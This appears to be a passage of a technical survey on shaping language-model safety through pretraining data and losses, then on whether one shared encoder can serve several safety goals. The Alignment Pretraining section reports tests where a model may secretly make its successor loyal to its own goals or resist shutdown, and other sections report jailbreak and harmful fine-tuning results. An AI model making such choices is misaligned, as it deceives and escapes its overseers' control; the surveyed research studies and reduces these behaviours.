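Controlled comparisons of the two objectives have mostly measured other outcomes. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) tests which kind of model learns better when text is scarce, with the architecture and data held fixed. *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses the same data and computation for both and compares training dynamics, convergence and the quality of the generated text. A model could do well on these measures and still be poorly calibrated or state more falsehoods.

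Filling in several tokens at once could introduce additional errors, because the model draws each token separately. If the evidence supports 3 March and 9 June equally, drawing the day and the month independently gives 9 March or 3 June half the time, although nothing supports either date. A model that fills in the day first and then predicts the month from it avoids this but needs an extra step.

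## Building safety into language-model pretraining

A model trained by next-token prediction learns to imitate its training text, including any insults, private details and harmful instructions in it. Developers usually correct this in post-training, but they can also act earlier by changing the pretraining loss or the training text.

### Ordinary training and five alternatives

*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) compared both kinds of change. The researchers trained models with 124 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, on 3.32 billion tokens each. They divided every document $x$ into segments $x^1, x^2, \dots$, which were sentences or lines of code, and used a program to give each segment a score $R(x^i)$.

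Each of the three tasks had its own score. For toxicity, the score was minus the probability that a sentence was toxic, according to a classifier. For personal information, it was minus the number of names, email addresses and similar details per character. For code style, it was minus the number of violations of Python's style guide per character.

Ordinary training ignores the scores and uses the next-token loss, which here is the sum of $-\log p(x^i \mid x^{<i})$ over the segments, with $x^{<i}$ for all the earlier ones. Filtering uses the same loss but skips any document whose average score $\bar{R}(x)$ is not above a threshold $t$:

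$$L_{\text{filter}} = -\mathbf{1}[\bar{R}(x) > t]\sum_i \log p(x^i \mid x^{<i}).$$

The model then reads the remaining documents more than once to reach the same number of tokens.

Conditional training keeps every document and puts a tag $c^i$ before each segment. The tag is "good" if $R(x^i) \ge t$ and "bad" otherwise, and the model learns to predict the tagged text:

$$L_{\text{cond}} = -\log p(c^1, x^1, c^2, x^2, \dots).$$

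To generate text, the user starts the model with a "good" tag.

Unlikelihood training uses the ordinary loss for good segments and lowers the probability of each token $x^i_j$ in the bad ones. With $h_{ij}$ for all the text before that token and $\alpha$ for the strength of the penalty,

$$L_{\text{unl}} = -\sum_{i:\,R(x^i)>t} \log p(x^i \mid x^{<i}) \;-\; \alpha \sum_{i:\,R(x^i)\le t}\;\sum_j \log\big(1-p(x^i_j \mid h_{ij})\big).$$

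A toxic sentence also contains harmless words such as "the", and the second term makes those less likely too.

Reward-weighted regression gives better segments more weight:

$$L_{\text{RWR}} = -\sum_i e^{R(x^i)/\beta}\,\log p(x^i \mid x^{<i}).$$

If $\beta = 1$, a sentence that is certainly toxic still has $e^{-1} \approx 37\%$ of the weight of a clean one, so the model continues to learn from it. Advantage-weighted regression adds a second output $V_{ij}$, which predicts the segment's score from the text so far, and weights each token by how far the actual score exceeds the prediction:

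$$L_{\text{AWR}} = -\alpha\sum_{i,j} e^{(R(x^i)-V_{ij})/\beta}\log p(x^i_j \mid h_{ij}) + (1-\alpha)\sum_{i,j}\big(V_{ij}-R(x^i)\big)^2.$$

Korbak and colleagues had each model write 4,096 texts and scored them with the same programs. They measured general ability by the KL divergence from GPT-3, which is larger if the model gives a low probability to text that GPT-3 writes. Conditional training offered the best trade-off between the text scores and general ability. It lowered average toxicity from 0.0141 to 0.0011, and in all three tasks no other alternative beat it on one measure without doing worse on the other. Filtering came closest and produced the cleanest code, but it reduced general ability more than any other method in the tasks on personal information and code style. The two weighted losses improved the text scores only slightly and also reduced general ability.

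Other methods beat conditional training on some tests. Unlikelihood training held up best when another language model searched for prompts that would provoke toxic replies, although it was the least robust method for personal information. Filtering did better than conditional training on programming problems. All the models' scores kept getting worse over ten rounds of adversarial prompts.

The advantage of the tags follows from what log loss teaches. Ordinary training learns the whole mixture

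$$p(x) = p(\text{good})\,p(x \mid \text{good}) + p(\text{bad})\,p(x \mid \text{bad})$$

and generates from all of it. Conditional training learns both parts but generates only from the first, so the model can learn grammar and facts from a toxic document without reproducing its tone. Both of the strongest alternatives, conditional training and filtering, keep the ordinary log loss and change only the text.

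Starting conditional training earlier also helped. Using it throughout pretraining gave a personal-information score of 0.0013 (lower is better), compared with 0.0018 when it was used only for the second half of the tokens and 0.0023 when it was used only for the last tenth. In all these results, the same program scored both the training text and the finished model's output, so a model that had learned to produce undesirable text that the program missed would look better than it was.

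### Removing, rewriting and refusing

Later work mostly kept next-token prediction and changed the data. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on text that classifiers had rated from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful). They rewrote documents rated 1 to 3 to explain what was harmful about their subjects. For example, a web page about a lynching postcard became a conversation in which a parent explains the history to a child. They turned documents rated 4 or 5 into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, and then into educational articles about the ethics of such requests.

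Finally, they inserted a harm tag into harmful text at random, at about 5% of positions. When the model generates text, a decoding method keeps several candidate continuations, discards the half most likely to be followed by the tag, and chooses among the rest by ordinary probability.

Before any post-training, the harmful-compliance rate (the "attack success rate" in these papers) was 44% for a model trained on ordinary web text and 11% for the safety-pretrained one. After the same safety post-training, every model's rate was close to zero. The differences returned after fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems unrelated to safety.

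| Pretraining text | Harmful-compliance rate after maths fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8 |
| Only documents rated 0 | 43.8 |
| With rewritten documents added | 33.6 |
| With refusal dialogues added as well | 25.1 |
| With ethics articles added as well | 20.0 |
| With harm tags added as well | about 8 |

Maini and colleagues conclude that training only on safe text makes a model less safe, because it never learns how to respond to harmful material. The 5-point rise is weak evidence for this, since two pretraining runs on the same data can differ by several points. The fall from 38.8% to 20.0% is much harder to explain by chance. The result in the last row probably also depends on the special decoding method. Adding the tags only in post-training left the rate at about 30%.

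These changes had little effect on general ability. Average accuracy on nine benchmarks was 42.8% with ordinary text and 42.9% with the rewritten documents, refusals and ethics articles. The paper's introduction mentions a modest increase in over-refusal, but its test on 300 harmless requests about sensitive subjects found none.

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) gives a possible reason why some harmful text helps. Models trained on more toxic text became better at recognising toxicity, and their internal features for it were less mixed with other features. They wrote more toxic text at first, but methods for reducing toxicity then worked better on them. A correction aimed at a distinct feature presumably disturbs the rest of the model less. Beyond some point, though, more toxic text can make the model harder to correct.

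### Keeping a model from learning something

Filtering works much better when the aim is to prevent a model from learning specific facts. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. Their stricter filter dropped every document containing two or more terms from a blocklist, which removed 8.42% of documents in the main training stage and 9.36% in the final stage. A milder version used a classifier to check the suspect documents in the final stage and removed only 4.96% of that stage's documents. Filtering used less than 1% as much computation as training.

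O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on WMDP-Bio, multiple-choice biology questions used as a less dangerous proxy for knowledge about weapons. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the original questions right, compared with 25% for guessing, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others, and on this version the filtered models scored no better than chance. The filtered models lost no measurable ability in unrelated subjects.

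The missing knowledge was also hard to restore. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of related text, while earlier safeguards added in post-training had failed within several hundred steps. The researchers point out that 10,000 steps is still not much in absolute terms. Anyone who releases a model's weights also cannot control how much further training others do.

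Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information in its input. When a passage containing the answer came with the question, filtered models answered about as well as unfiltered ones. Circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text, reduced this ability, so the two methods complement each other. No combination of methods resisted further training and supplied text when the two were tested together. Adding deliberately false documents about biological threats did not improve on filtering and often raised the filtered models' scores.

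O'Brien and colleagues suggest that their results differ from those on toxic text because knowledge and behaviour come from different kinds of evidence. A precise laboratory fact appears in few documents, and a model that has read none of them can't guess it. Being rude or complying with a request requires no rare facts, so a model can learn to do either from almost any text. The explanation is plausible, but nobody has yet tested it by filtering both kinds of text from the same training data.

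### Harmful answers from harmless text

Even a perfect filter would fail if a model could work out the missing facts from what remains. *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests this in an artificial world of invented relations between drugs and health outcomes. A statement that a drug leads to heart failure counts as harmless, because patients need to know about side effects, but naming a drug in response to a request for something that causes heart failure counts as harmful.

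The researchers removed all the harmful statements from the pretraining data, trained a small model on the rest and taught it to refuse harmful requests. It still gave harmful answers in 30.6% of cases under an attack on its responses and in 43.2% after fine-tuning on harmless data, because it could reverse the relations it had learned. When they rewrote the harmful statements as warnings instead, the rates were 43.0% and 62.0%. Removing every mention of a harmful outcome brought both rates close to zero, but accuracy on safe questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%. A medical assistant trained without those mentions would know much less about side effects.

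Li and colleagues propose adding regular safety reflections to the pretraining text instead. They divide each document into segments of about 100 words and put a short verdict after each one, produced by a small safety classifier. The verdict is either "safe" or "unsafe" with a category such as violence. After an unsafe verdict the text ends, which teaches the model to stop. With $s^k$ for segment $k$ and $r^k$ for its verdict, the loss is the ordinary one on the combined text:

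$$L = -\sum_k \Big[\log p(s^k \mid s^{<k}, r^{<k}) + \log p(r^k \mid s^{\le k}, r^{<k})\Big].$$

These verdicts come after a segment, so the model learns to judge what it has just written, whereas Korbak and colleagues' tags come before a segment and indicate what kind of text to write. In the artificial world, reflection lowered the two rates to 7.6% and 2.2%, with 75.0% accuracy on safe questions.

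The team also trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of real text and compared reflection throughout training with reflection only in post-training. Starting in pretraining raised the share of unsafe responses that the model flagged from 80.35% to 91.22%, but lowered the share of its flags that were correct from 97.75% to 94.89%. For every 100 unsafe responses, the model therefore missed about 9 instead of 20 but raised about 5 false alarms instead of 2. This trade-off is good for most purposes, though the extra false alarms could add to over-refusal. Starting reflection in pretraining also lowered harmful-compliance rates under attack at every model size tested, from 135 million to 4 billion parameters.

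Robustness to fine-tuning depends on who controls the model. In the main tests, the provider added a few safety examples to every fine-tuning dataset and prompted the model to reflect before each response. The harmful-compliance rate was 0% after harmless fine-tuning and 7% after fine-tuning on harmful data. Without these two measures, the rates were 20.75% and 79.5%. Reflection may therefore suit a company that offers fine-tuning through its own service, but it gives little protection to a model whose weights anyone can download.

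### Documents about AI systems

Pretraining text also contains science fiction about hostile machines and research papers on how AI systems might deceive people. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether such text affects how a model acts when told that it is an AI assistant. They trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models on about 550 billion tokens each and gave them 4,174 two-option questions. In one question, the model has to design its successor and can either give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the model's own goals.

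For 2,671 of the questions, other language models wrote thousands of documents, such as news articles, research papers and stories, about AI systems in similar situations. They wrote none for the remaining 1,503. One of the four models trained on documents in which the AI system makes the acceptable choice, and another on documents in which it makes the misaligned one. In both cases, these documents made up about 1% of the training data.

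| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, questions with matching documents (%) | Misaligned choices, other questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45 | 40 |
| Text about AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51 | 40 |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9 | 6 |

The second column of results matters most, because a model could do well in the first by remembering a document about the same situation. The fall from 40% to 6% suggests that the model learned something more general about how AI systems choose. The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker, because adding them made no difference on the other questions, and 51% is about what a model with no preference would score. Still, removing text about AI lowered both rates considerably, so ordinary web text does seem to push models towards the misaligned options.

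The documents about aligned AI also worked when the researchers added them late. In base models, adding them only near the end of training had a larger effect than spreading them throughout, with at most a tenth as many synthetic tokens. After post-training, the rate was 13.2% with documents throughout and 15.2% with documents only in the final 1% of training. A developer could therefore try the method on an existing base model. Korbak and colleagues, by contrast, found that starting early works better. Their models had to stop imitating something common in the training text, whereas detailed examples of AI systems making good choices are probably rare in ordinary text, so adding a few late may have a large effect.

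The method lowered average accuracy on seven benchmarks from 49% to between 45% and 47%. When the documents were included throughout training, accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 66% to 55%. Tice and colleagues could not afford to repeat the pretraining runs, so some of these losses may be due to chance. The documents also did not protect models against emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of unsafe examples makes a model behave badly in general. Choices between two written options are also only a proxy for how a system would act.

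### When to start

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested when to introduce the rewritten documents, refusals and harm tags from Maini and colleagues' work. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. Training switched from only safe text to the mixture with the safety interventions at the start, after 20% of the tokens, after 60%, or never.

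The best starting time depended on the metric and the decoding method. Ordinary sampling picks each token at random from the ten most likely. Harm-tag decoding discards continuations that are likely to lead to the tag.

| Measure | Ordinary sampling | Harm-tag decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance, base model | Lowest with a start at 20% or 60%, highest with safe text only | Lowest with a start at 0% |
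| Harmful compliance after post-training | Lowest with a start at 20% or 60% | Lowest with a start at 0% |
| Harmful compliance after maths fine-tuning | Lowest with a start at about 20% | Lowest with a start at 0% |
| Resistance to automatically optimised attacks | Little difference | Highest with a start at 20% or 60% |
| Refusal of harmless requests | Slightly lower with a start at 0% or 20% | Slightly higher with a start at 0% or 20% |

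Changing only the decoding method, with the same model weights, can change which pretraining schedule looks safest. A developer who uses ordinary sampling should probably start safety interventions 20% of the way through pretraining, while one who uses harm-tag decoding should start them at the beginning. Compared with a later start, starting at the beginning would make the model less resistant to optimised attacks and slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests, although the answers it did give would more often be helpful.

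Safe text alone did worst for base models under ordinary sampling, which agrees with Maini and colleagues' result after fine-tuning. The two papers share most of their authors, data and training setup, so the agreement is not fully independent confirmation. General ability changed little, with averages over seven benchmarks of 37.2% for a start at 0%, 36.7% at 20%, 35.6% at 60% and 36.1% for safe text alone. Much of the difference came from TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, where the score was 12.7% for a start at 0% and 6.0% for safe text alone.

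Sam and colleagues suggest that a later start lets a model learn language and general knowledge first, so it can connect the safety lessons to concepts it already has. Harm-tag decoding needs a reliable link between the tag and harmful text, and longer training strengthens that link. Neither explanation has direct experimental support yet, though an early start makes safe and harmful text easier to tell apart in the model's representations.

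Models that start later also train on less safety data. A model that switches at 20% trains on the new mixture for 480 billion tokens, compared with 240 billion for one that switches at 60%. Sam and colleagues reply that the amount can't be the whole explanation, because more of this data did not consistently make the models safer. But there could be a best amount, as there seems to be for toxic text, and that would produce the same pattern. A better test would give every model the same number of safety tokens and vary only when they appear in training. The error bars are also too narrow for comparing schedules, because they come from repeated sampling and leave out the variation between pretraining runs.

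### How much survives post-training

In Maini and colleagues' experiments, the benefit of safety pretraining showed only after further fine-tuning, but Tice and colleagues found a difference directly after post-training. They gave all four models the same post-training, on about 2.15 million example conversations followed by 270,000 pairs of better and worse responses. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained on ordinary text chose the misaligned option 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model pretrained with added documents about aligned AI. The gap between them was 36 points before post-training and 25 points after.

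That may overstate how much of the effect would survive post-training at a large company. The safety examples in the post-training data dealt mostly with toxic language and dangerous requests, while the test questions were about deception, power and resistance to shutdown. Post-training aimed at those subjects might close more of the gap. The model pretrained on documents about aligned AI became slightly more misaligned during post-training, which Tice and colleagues attribute to this mismatch between the safety examples and the test questions. After post-training, the model pretrained on documents about misaligned AI was better aligned than the one trained on ordinary text. This resembles the earlier result that including toxic data in pretraining made later correction easier.

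Google DeepMind's interpretability team studied much larger models. The team took pretrained-only versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash and gave them supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example responses. It then compared them with the production versions, which had also gone through later stages such as reinforcement learning. The two kinds of model behaved very similarly on 50,000 real user prompts and in tests of moral dilemmas for AI systems, unsafe responses, over-refusal and cheating on programming tasks.

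The team concludes that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning together account for most of Gemini's safety-relevant behaviour. The experiment can't show how much each contributes, because both versions of each model had the same pretraining. Fine-tuning might account for nearly all of the behaviour, in which case changing the pretraining data would make little difference. To find out, the team would have to apply the same fine-tuning to models with different pretraining, as Tice and colleagues did on a smaller scale. The team also warns that the result may not hold for other companies' models or later versions of Gemini.

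If pretraining does give a model more durable refusals, a developer might want them without paying for a new pretraining run. Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Native Safety Travel?*, tried to transfer them by distillation from the safety-pretrained model that Maini and colleagues had released. The student model writes its own response $\hat{y}$ to a prompt, and training moves its next-token probabilities towards the teacher's at every step:

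$$L = \mathbb{E}_{\hat{y}}\Big[\sum_l \sum_v p_l(v)\,\log\frac{p_l(v)}{q_l(v)}\Big].$$

Here $p_l(v)$ and $q_l(v)$ are the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to token $v$ at position $l$. A second loss on ordinary instruction data preserves the student's general ability. The table shows average harmful-compliance rates for models with 1.7 billion parameters.

| Model | Before maths fine-tuning (%) | After maths fine-tuning (%) | General ability (%) |
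|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-pretrained, with post-training | 0.16 | 0.80 | 27.4 |
| Ordinary pretraining, safety post-training only | 2.58 | 14.16 | 48.0 |
| Distilled from a teacher with safety post-training only | 1.78 | 15.82 | 48.1 |
| Distilled on responses written by the safety-pretrained teacher | 0.31 | 15.47 | 46.5 |
| Distilled on the student's own responses | 0.16 | 5.16 | 48.2 |

All five models looked safe before fine-tuning. Afterwards, the last student had about two thirds of the teacher's advantage over safety post-training alone. The two comparison students did no better than ordinary safety post-training, so both the teacher's pretraining and the use of the student's own responses seem to matter. The result also weakens the claim that durable refusals have to come from a model's own pretraining, since the last student acquired much of this durability after pretraining.

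Absolute rates like these are hard to compare between papers. After maths fine-tuning, the same family of safety-pretrained models had a rate of about 8% in Maini and colleagues' tests and 0.80% in these tests, although both used the same four sets of harmful requests.

Transfer to larger models from another family was weaker. Distillation lowered the rate after maths fine-tuning from 18.74% to 11.57% in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, and from 16.66% to 11.86% in an 8-billion-parameter one. The advantage also shrank when the fine-tuning data included harmful examples. In a separate test of the 1.7-billion-parameter student, the rate with no harmful data was 21.4% with distillation and 38.4% without. With 10% harmful data, the rates were 51.0% and 57.4%, and from 20% upwards there was no clear difference. At 20%, the safety-pretrained teacher's rate was still 23.2%.

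Shang and colleagues also used one of O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models as the teacher in distillation, to remove knowledge of hazardous biology from another model. The student scored 31.3% on the biology questions before fine-tuning on maths and 32.0% after it. A standard method for removing knowledge reached a lower score at first, 28.1%, but the score rose to 36.3% after the same fine-tuning. Distillation reduced general ability more, with an average of 51.4% compared with 56.9% for the standard method.

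The researchers attribute their safety-pretrained teacher's low general ability to safety pretraining. The teacher scored only 27.4% on average, much lower than its ordinary counterpart. But other differences in how the two released models were trained are a more likely reason for the gap, because Maini and colleagues found no such drop in their own comparison. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, their model trained on unmodified web text scored 27.4%, and the one trained with rewritten documents, refusals and ethics articles scored 28.8%.

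## Whether one representation can serve several safety goals

A developer who ships one encoder would like to leave it unchanged and train a light head for each safety goal. For tissue slides, one head might find tumours, another might flag slides from an unfamiliar source, and a third might catch edited files. Hesse and colleagues found that many metrics improve together across image models, but a correlation across models doesn't show that any single representation can meet every goal. For that, four premises have to hold:

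1. The representation contains the information that every goal needs.
2. The goals do not require contradictory invariances.
3. A light head, or a prompt in the case of a language model, can read each goal off the representation.
4. Sharing the encoder does not make all the safeguards fail together.

### Information for unknown conditions

For distribution shift, Ruan, Dubois and Maddison (2022), in *Optimal Representations for Covariate Shift*, worked out exactly what a representation needs. A developer trains a head on one kind of data, the source, and uses it on another, the target. The source might be photographs and the target sketches. Several heads may fit the source equally well, so the paper assumes the worst of them:

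$$R = \mathbb{E}_{s,t}\Big[\max_{h \in H_s} R_t(h)\Big],$$

where $H_s$ contains the heads with the lowest possible loss on source $s$, and $R_t(h)$ is the loss of head $h$ on target $t$.

Suppose the correct label never depends on the kind of data, and every class appears in every kind. An encoder is then optimal if and only if a single head can perform as well as possible on all kinds of data and every kind produces the same set of vectors. If sketches of dogs get vectors that no photograph has, a head trained on photographs can assign them any label without raising its training loss. If they get the same vectors as photographs of cats, the head will label them as cats.

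Ruan and colleagues also prove that nobody can guarantee such an encoder without some knowledge of the target. They compare an encoder chosen using only the source with a constant encoder, which gives every image the same vector. For each new target on which the chosen encoder does better, there are many on which it does worse. But real shifts, such as a new scanner, usually keep much of the old structure, so an encoder can still do well on them.

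In a test on photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, the researchers deliberately trained bad heads by adding mislabelled images from the target style to the training data. The average log-likelihood on the target style was −0.8 when the encoder had trained on all four styles, which corresponds to a probability of about 45% for the correct class. It fell to −4.2, or about 1.5%, when the encoder had not trained on the target style.

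A more realistic test used photographs from automatic wildlife cameras. A CLIP model with extra training for robustness reached 40.6% on an unseen target, while a version whose extra training included labelled images from the target reached 76.5%. Because of those labelled images, the gap overstates the value of knowing about the shift alone.

Ruan and colleagues suggest that CLIP comes close to the ideal because a sketch and a photograph of a dog tend to have similar captions. On the four styles, CLIP's ResNet-50 scored 92.0% and DINO scored 76.1% after the same extra training. But the two models had learned from different images, and Fang and colleagues found that the choice of training images matters far more than captions for CLIP's robustness.

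Requiring all kinds of data to produce the same set of possible vectors also makes other safety goals harder to meet. If slides from two scanners share that set, any vector could have come from either scanner, so a head meant to flag slides from the new scanner loses much of its evidence. A head that flags new classes may be less affected, since the theory assumes that the classes stay the same.

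### The best distribution for unknown tasks

Balestriero and LeCun (2025) argue in *LeJEPA* that when the later tasks are unknown, an encoder's vectors should follow an isotropic Gaussian, a bell-shaped cloud with the same spread in every direction. Their training method, also called LeJEPA, adds a penalty to a JEPA's prediction loss. The penalty projects a batch of vectors onto random directions and measures how far each projection departs from a standard bell curve.

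A linear probe trained with a penalty of strength $\lambda$ on large weights learns only a fraction $v/(v+\lambda)$ of the correct dependence on a feature with variance $v$. If two independent features each have variance 1 and $\lambda = 0.1$, the probe learns 91% of the dependence on either feature. If the variances are 1.9 and 0.1, which have the same total, it learns 95% for one and only 50% for the other. For a fixed total variance, equal variances therefore give the best result on whichever task the probe does worst. For nearest-neighbour and similar probes, Balestriero and LeCun prove that the Gaussian shape minimises the main term of the bias.

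They also prove that, without a penalty, unequal variances make the probe's weights vary more from one training sample to the next. In the example, the total variance of the weights is about five times as high. This does no harm by itself, because an unpenalized least-squares probe makes the same predictions however the developer rescales the features.

Das and Chaudhari (2026) object in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* that real tasks are not the worst case. In the example above, a task that depends only on the high-variance feature does better with unequal variances. They also find that LeJEPA doesn't produce its target distribution. When they optimised batches to pass LeJEPA's penalty while using only 32 of 64 dimensions, 90% passed.

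Part of the reason is a conflict inside the loss. If all views of image $i$ have vectors of length $\rho_i$, and $D_i$ measures how much their directions disagree, the term that pulls the views together is proportional to

$$\sum_i \rho_i^2 D_i.$$

This sum is lowest when the images with the most disagreement get the shortest vectors, so ambiguous images tend to have short ones. In an isotropic Gaussian, length and direction are independent. LeJEPA's penalty gave 78.9% accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes. A stricter penalty that also enforced this independence gave 80.0%, or 81.0% with the independence term removed. Das and Chaudhari derive a method from this that uses vector length as a confidence score to detect images from outside the training domain without labels. Detecting such images is a safety goal, and it benefits from structure that the isotropic Gaussian would remove.

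According to *LocaLeJEPA* (2026), several other papers that dispute the Gaussian target use settings that violate LeJEPA's assumptions, such as vectors restricted to a sphere, so LeJEPA's proof doesn't apply to them. That defence doesn't work against Das and Chaudhari, whose vectors lie in ordinary Euclidean space. The optimality result is best read as supporting a safe default for a developer who knows nothing about later tasks. It doesn't account for what a developer may already know, such as that the encoder must detect unfamiliar images.

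### Contradictory invariances

Two goals conflict directly if one requires the same answer for two inputs and the other requires different answers. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) shows how adversarial robustness can create such a conflict. Let $\epsilon^*(x)$ be the size of the smallest change to image $x$ that would make a person assign it to a different class. If $\epsilon$ is larger than $\epsilon^*(x)$, a model that gives the same answer for every change up to $\epsilon$ must be wrong on some changed images. If $\epsilon$ is smaller, the model may still fail on larger changes that a person would consider harmless.

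No choice of $\epsilon$ avoids both problems, because pixel distance is a poor measure of how different two images look to people. The paper shows two changes of equal size to a photograph of a goldfinch, one that is invisible and one that replaces the bird with a pineapple. A distance that always placed images of the same class closer together than images of different classes would already solve the classification task, since each image could be classified by its nearest labelled neighbours.

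The experiment used handwritten digits with changes of up to 0.4 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Forty people labelled the altered images. An automatic method changed people's answer for 37 of 100 digits, and editing by hand did so for 88% of 50 digits. One tested model had a mathematical proof of at least 87% accuracy under any change of this size. It gave the original label for 96% of the automatically altered digits, but agreed with people on 63% of those and 12% of the hand-edited ones. The proof is correct, but its accuracy figure is based on the original labels, even where people now see a different digit.

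A limit of 0.4 is about 13 times the usual 8/255 for colour photographs. For CIFAR-10, Tramèr and colleagues cite evidence that changes of 25/255 can fool people and that changes of 32/255 can move an image from one class towards another. Most adversarial accuracies reported for CIFAR-10 therefore probably involve little forced conflict. But with digits, even training against changes below 0.1 made models do worse on the altered images than an undefended network. Adding rotations and shifts to the training reduced this problem but did not remove it.

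The conflict concerns a model's final answer, and Tramèr and colleagues point out that it implies nothing about the earlier layers. If the encoder preserves a difference between inputs, goals with separate outputs can each use or ignore it, as with adjustable invariance.

An encoder is harder to share safely when one task depends on small differences in the input. A forensic head that detects faint traces of editing needs an encoder that responds to changes of that size, and an attacker may be able to exploit that sensitivity against another head that shares the encoder.

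### How much robustness a head inherits

The risk to other heads depends on how far an attack can move the representation and how much weight each head gives to that movement. Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, prove a bound for linear heads. For $n$ images and a head with weights $W$,

$$L_{\text{adv}} - L_{\text{clean}} \le 2\,\max_j \lVert W_j\rVert_2 \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \epsilon}\lVert f(x_i+\delta) - f(x_i)\rVert_2 .$$

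The attack moves the representation by some distance. The score of class $j$ then changes by at most that distance times the length of its weight vector $W_j$, and cross-entropy changes by at most twice the largest change in any score. The average on the right needs no labels, so a developer can measure it before choosing a task's classes. A related condition guarantees a single prediction. With $s_j$ for the score of class $j$, no permitted change can alter the prediction $y$ if

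$$\lVert f(x+\delta) - f(x)\rVert_2 \le \min_{j \ne y} \frac{s_y - s_j}{\lVert W_y - W_j\rVert_2}$$

for every permitted $\delta$.

The researchers trained linear heads on two encoders that had gone through adversarial pretraining. The bounds below follow from their published measurements.

| Pretraining data | Task | Measured rise in loss under attack | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.74 | 8.6 |
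| CIFAR-100 | Clothing | 0.80 | 19.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | Landscapes and buildings | 0.47 | 6.5 |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 4.14 | 59.7 |
| ImageNet | Clothing | 9.40 | 212.8 |
| ImageNet | Landscapes and buildings | 0.14 | 7.7 |

The bound always holds but is about 12 to 55 times too high. It ranks the three tasks correctly for a given encoder, but it is less useful for choosing between encoders, because on landscapes and buildings the ImageNet encoder has the higher bound but the smaller rise in loss. The ImageNet encoder did badly on clothing, so robust pretraining on one set of images doesn't make every later task robust.

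Smaller head weights help limit the rise in loss. When Nern and colleagues penalised large weights, the longest weight vector for the CIFAR-100 encoder on CIFAR-10 shrank from 4.4 to 2.1, and the rise in loss fell from 0.74 to 0.46.

The bound is loose partly because it multiplies lengths without accounting for direction. An attack that moves the representation a long way has no effect on a linear head if the movement is perpendicular to all of the head's weight vectors. A sensitive representation can therefore support a robust head, provided the head is also accurate enough to be useful.

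### Clean accuracy and robustness from the same two features

Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, studies a case simple enough to calculate the best head exactly. Each example has a label $y$ of $+1$ or $-1$, and its features are $y$ times a random draw from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. An attacker may move the features by a distance of up to $\epsilon$. The weights with the lowest error under attack are

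$$w = (\Sigma + \tau I)^{-1}\mu, \qquad \text{with } \tau \text{ chosen so that } \tau\lVert w\rVert_2 = \epsilon.$$

Without an attack, $\tau = 0$. For any weights $w$, the attack can lower the score of the correct class by at most $\epsilon\lVert w\rVert_2$, so the error is

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{w\cdot\mu - \epsilon\lVert w\rVert_2}{\sqrt{w^\top \Sigma w}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative probability of a standard normal distribution.

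The table compares three linear heads under an attack of size 0.538, using two independent features with means $\mu = (1, 0.2)$ and variances $(1, 0.01)$. The second feature has a smaller mean, but it predicts the label better because it varies much less.

| Choice of head | Weights | Error without attack | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best without attack ($\tau = 0$) | (1, 20) | 1.3% | 99.5% |
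| Compromise ($\tau = 0.1$) | (0.91, 1.82) | 8.5% | 42% |
| Best under attack ($\tau = 1$) | (0.5, 0.198) | 14% | 31% |

The most accurate head relies on the consistent feature, which an attacker can push from 0.2 to below zero. The robust head relies mostly on the noisy feature, because the attack is too small to push that feature's average of 1 below zero. All three heads use the same representation, and nothing is missing from it, but no head is best for both accuracy and robustness.

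Training one head for clean accuracy and another for robust accuracy doesn't remove this conflict, because the system must still choose between their outputs without knowing whether someone has altered the input. Separate heads can each have their own weights when the tasks differ, as with finding tumours and flagging edited files, but accuracy with and without an attack concerns the same task. The conflict would disappear if both features had the same variance, because the best clean weights and the best robust weights would then point in the same direction.

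### Robustness through a prompt

Kumano then asks whether a pretrained model can find the robust weights from a prompt. The model is a linear transformer, a simplified transformer whose attention has no softmax. Its prompt contains $N$ unattacked labelled examples, followed by one input to classify. Each of the $T$ pretraining tasks rotates the features randomly, so the model has to infer from the examples which directions predict the label. Adversarial pretraining attacks only the final input.

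With enough layers, the adversarially pretrained model comes close to the lowest possible error under attack on new tasks. The excess error is at most on the order of $1/\sqrt{T} + 1/N$, so it vanishes as $T$ and $N$ grow. With standard pretraining, a fixed gap remains even with unlimited tasks and examples, unless there is no attack or all the useful features have the same variance.

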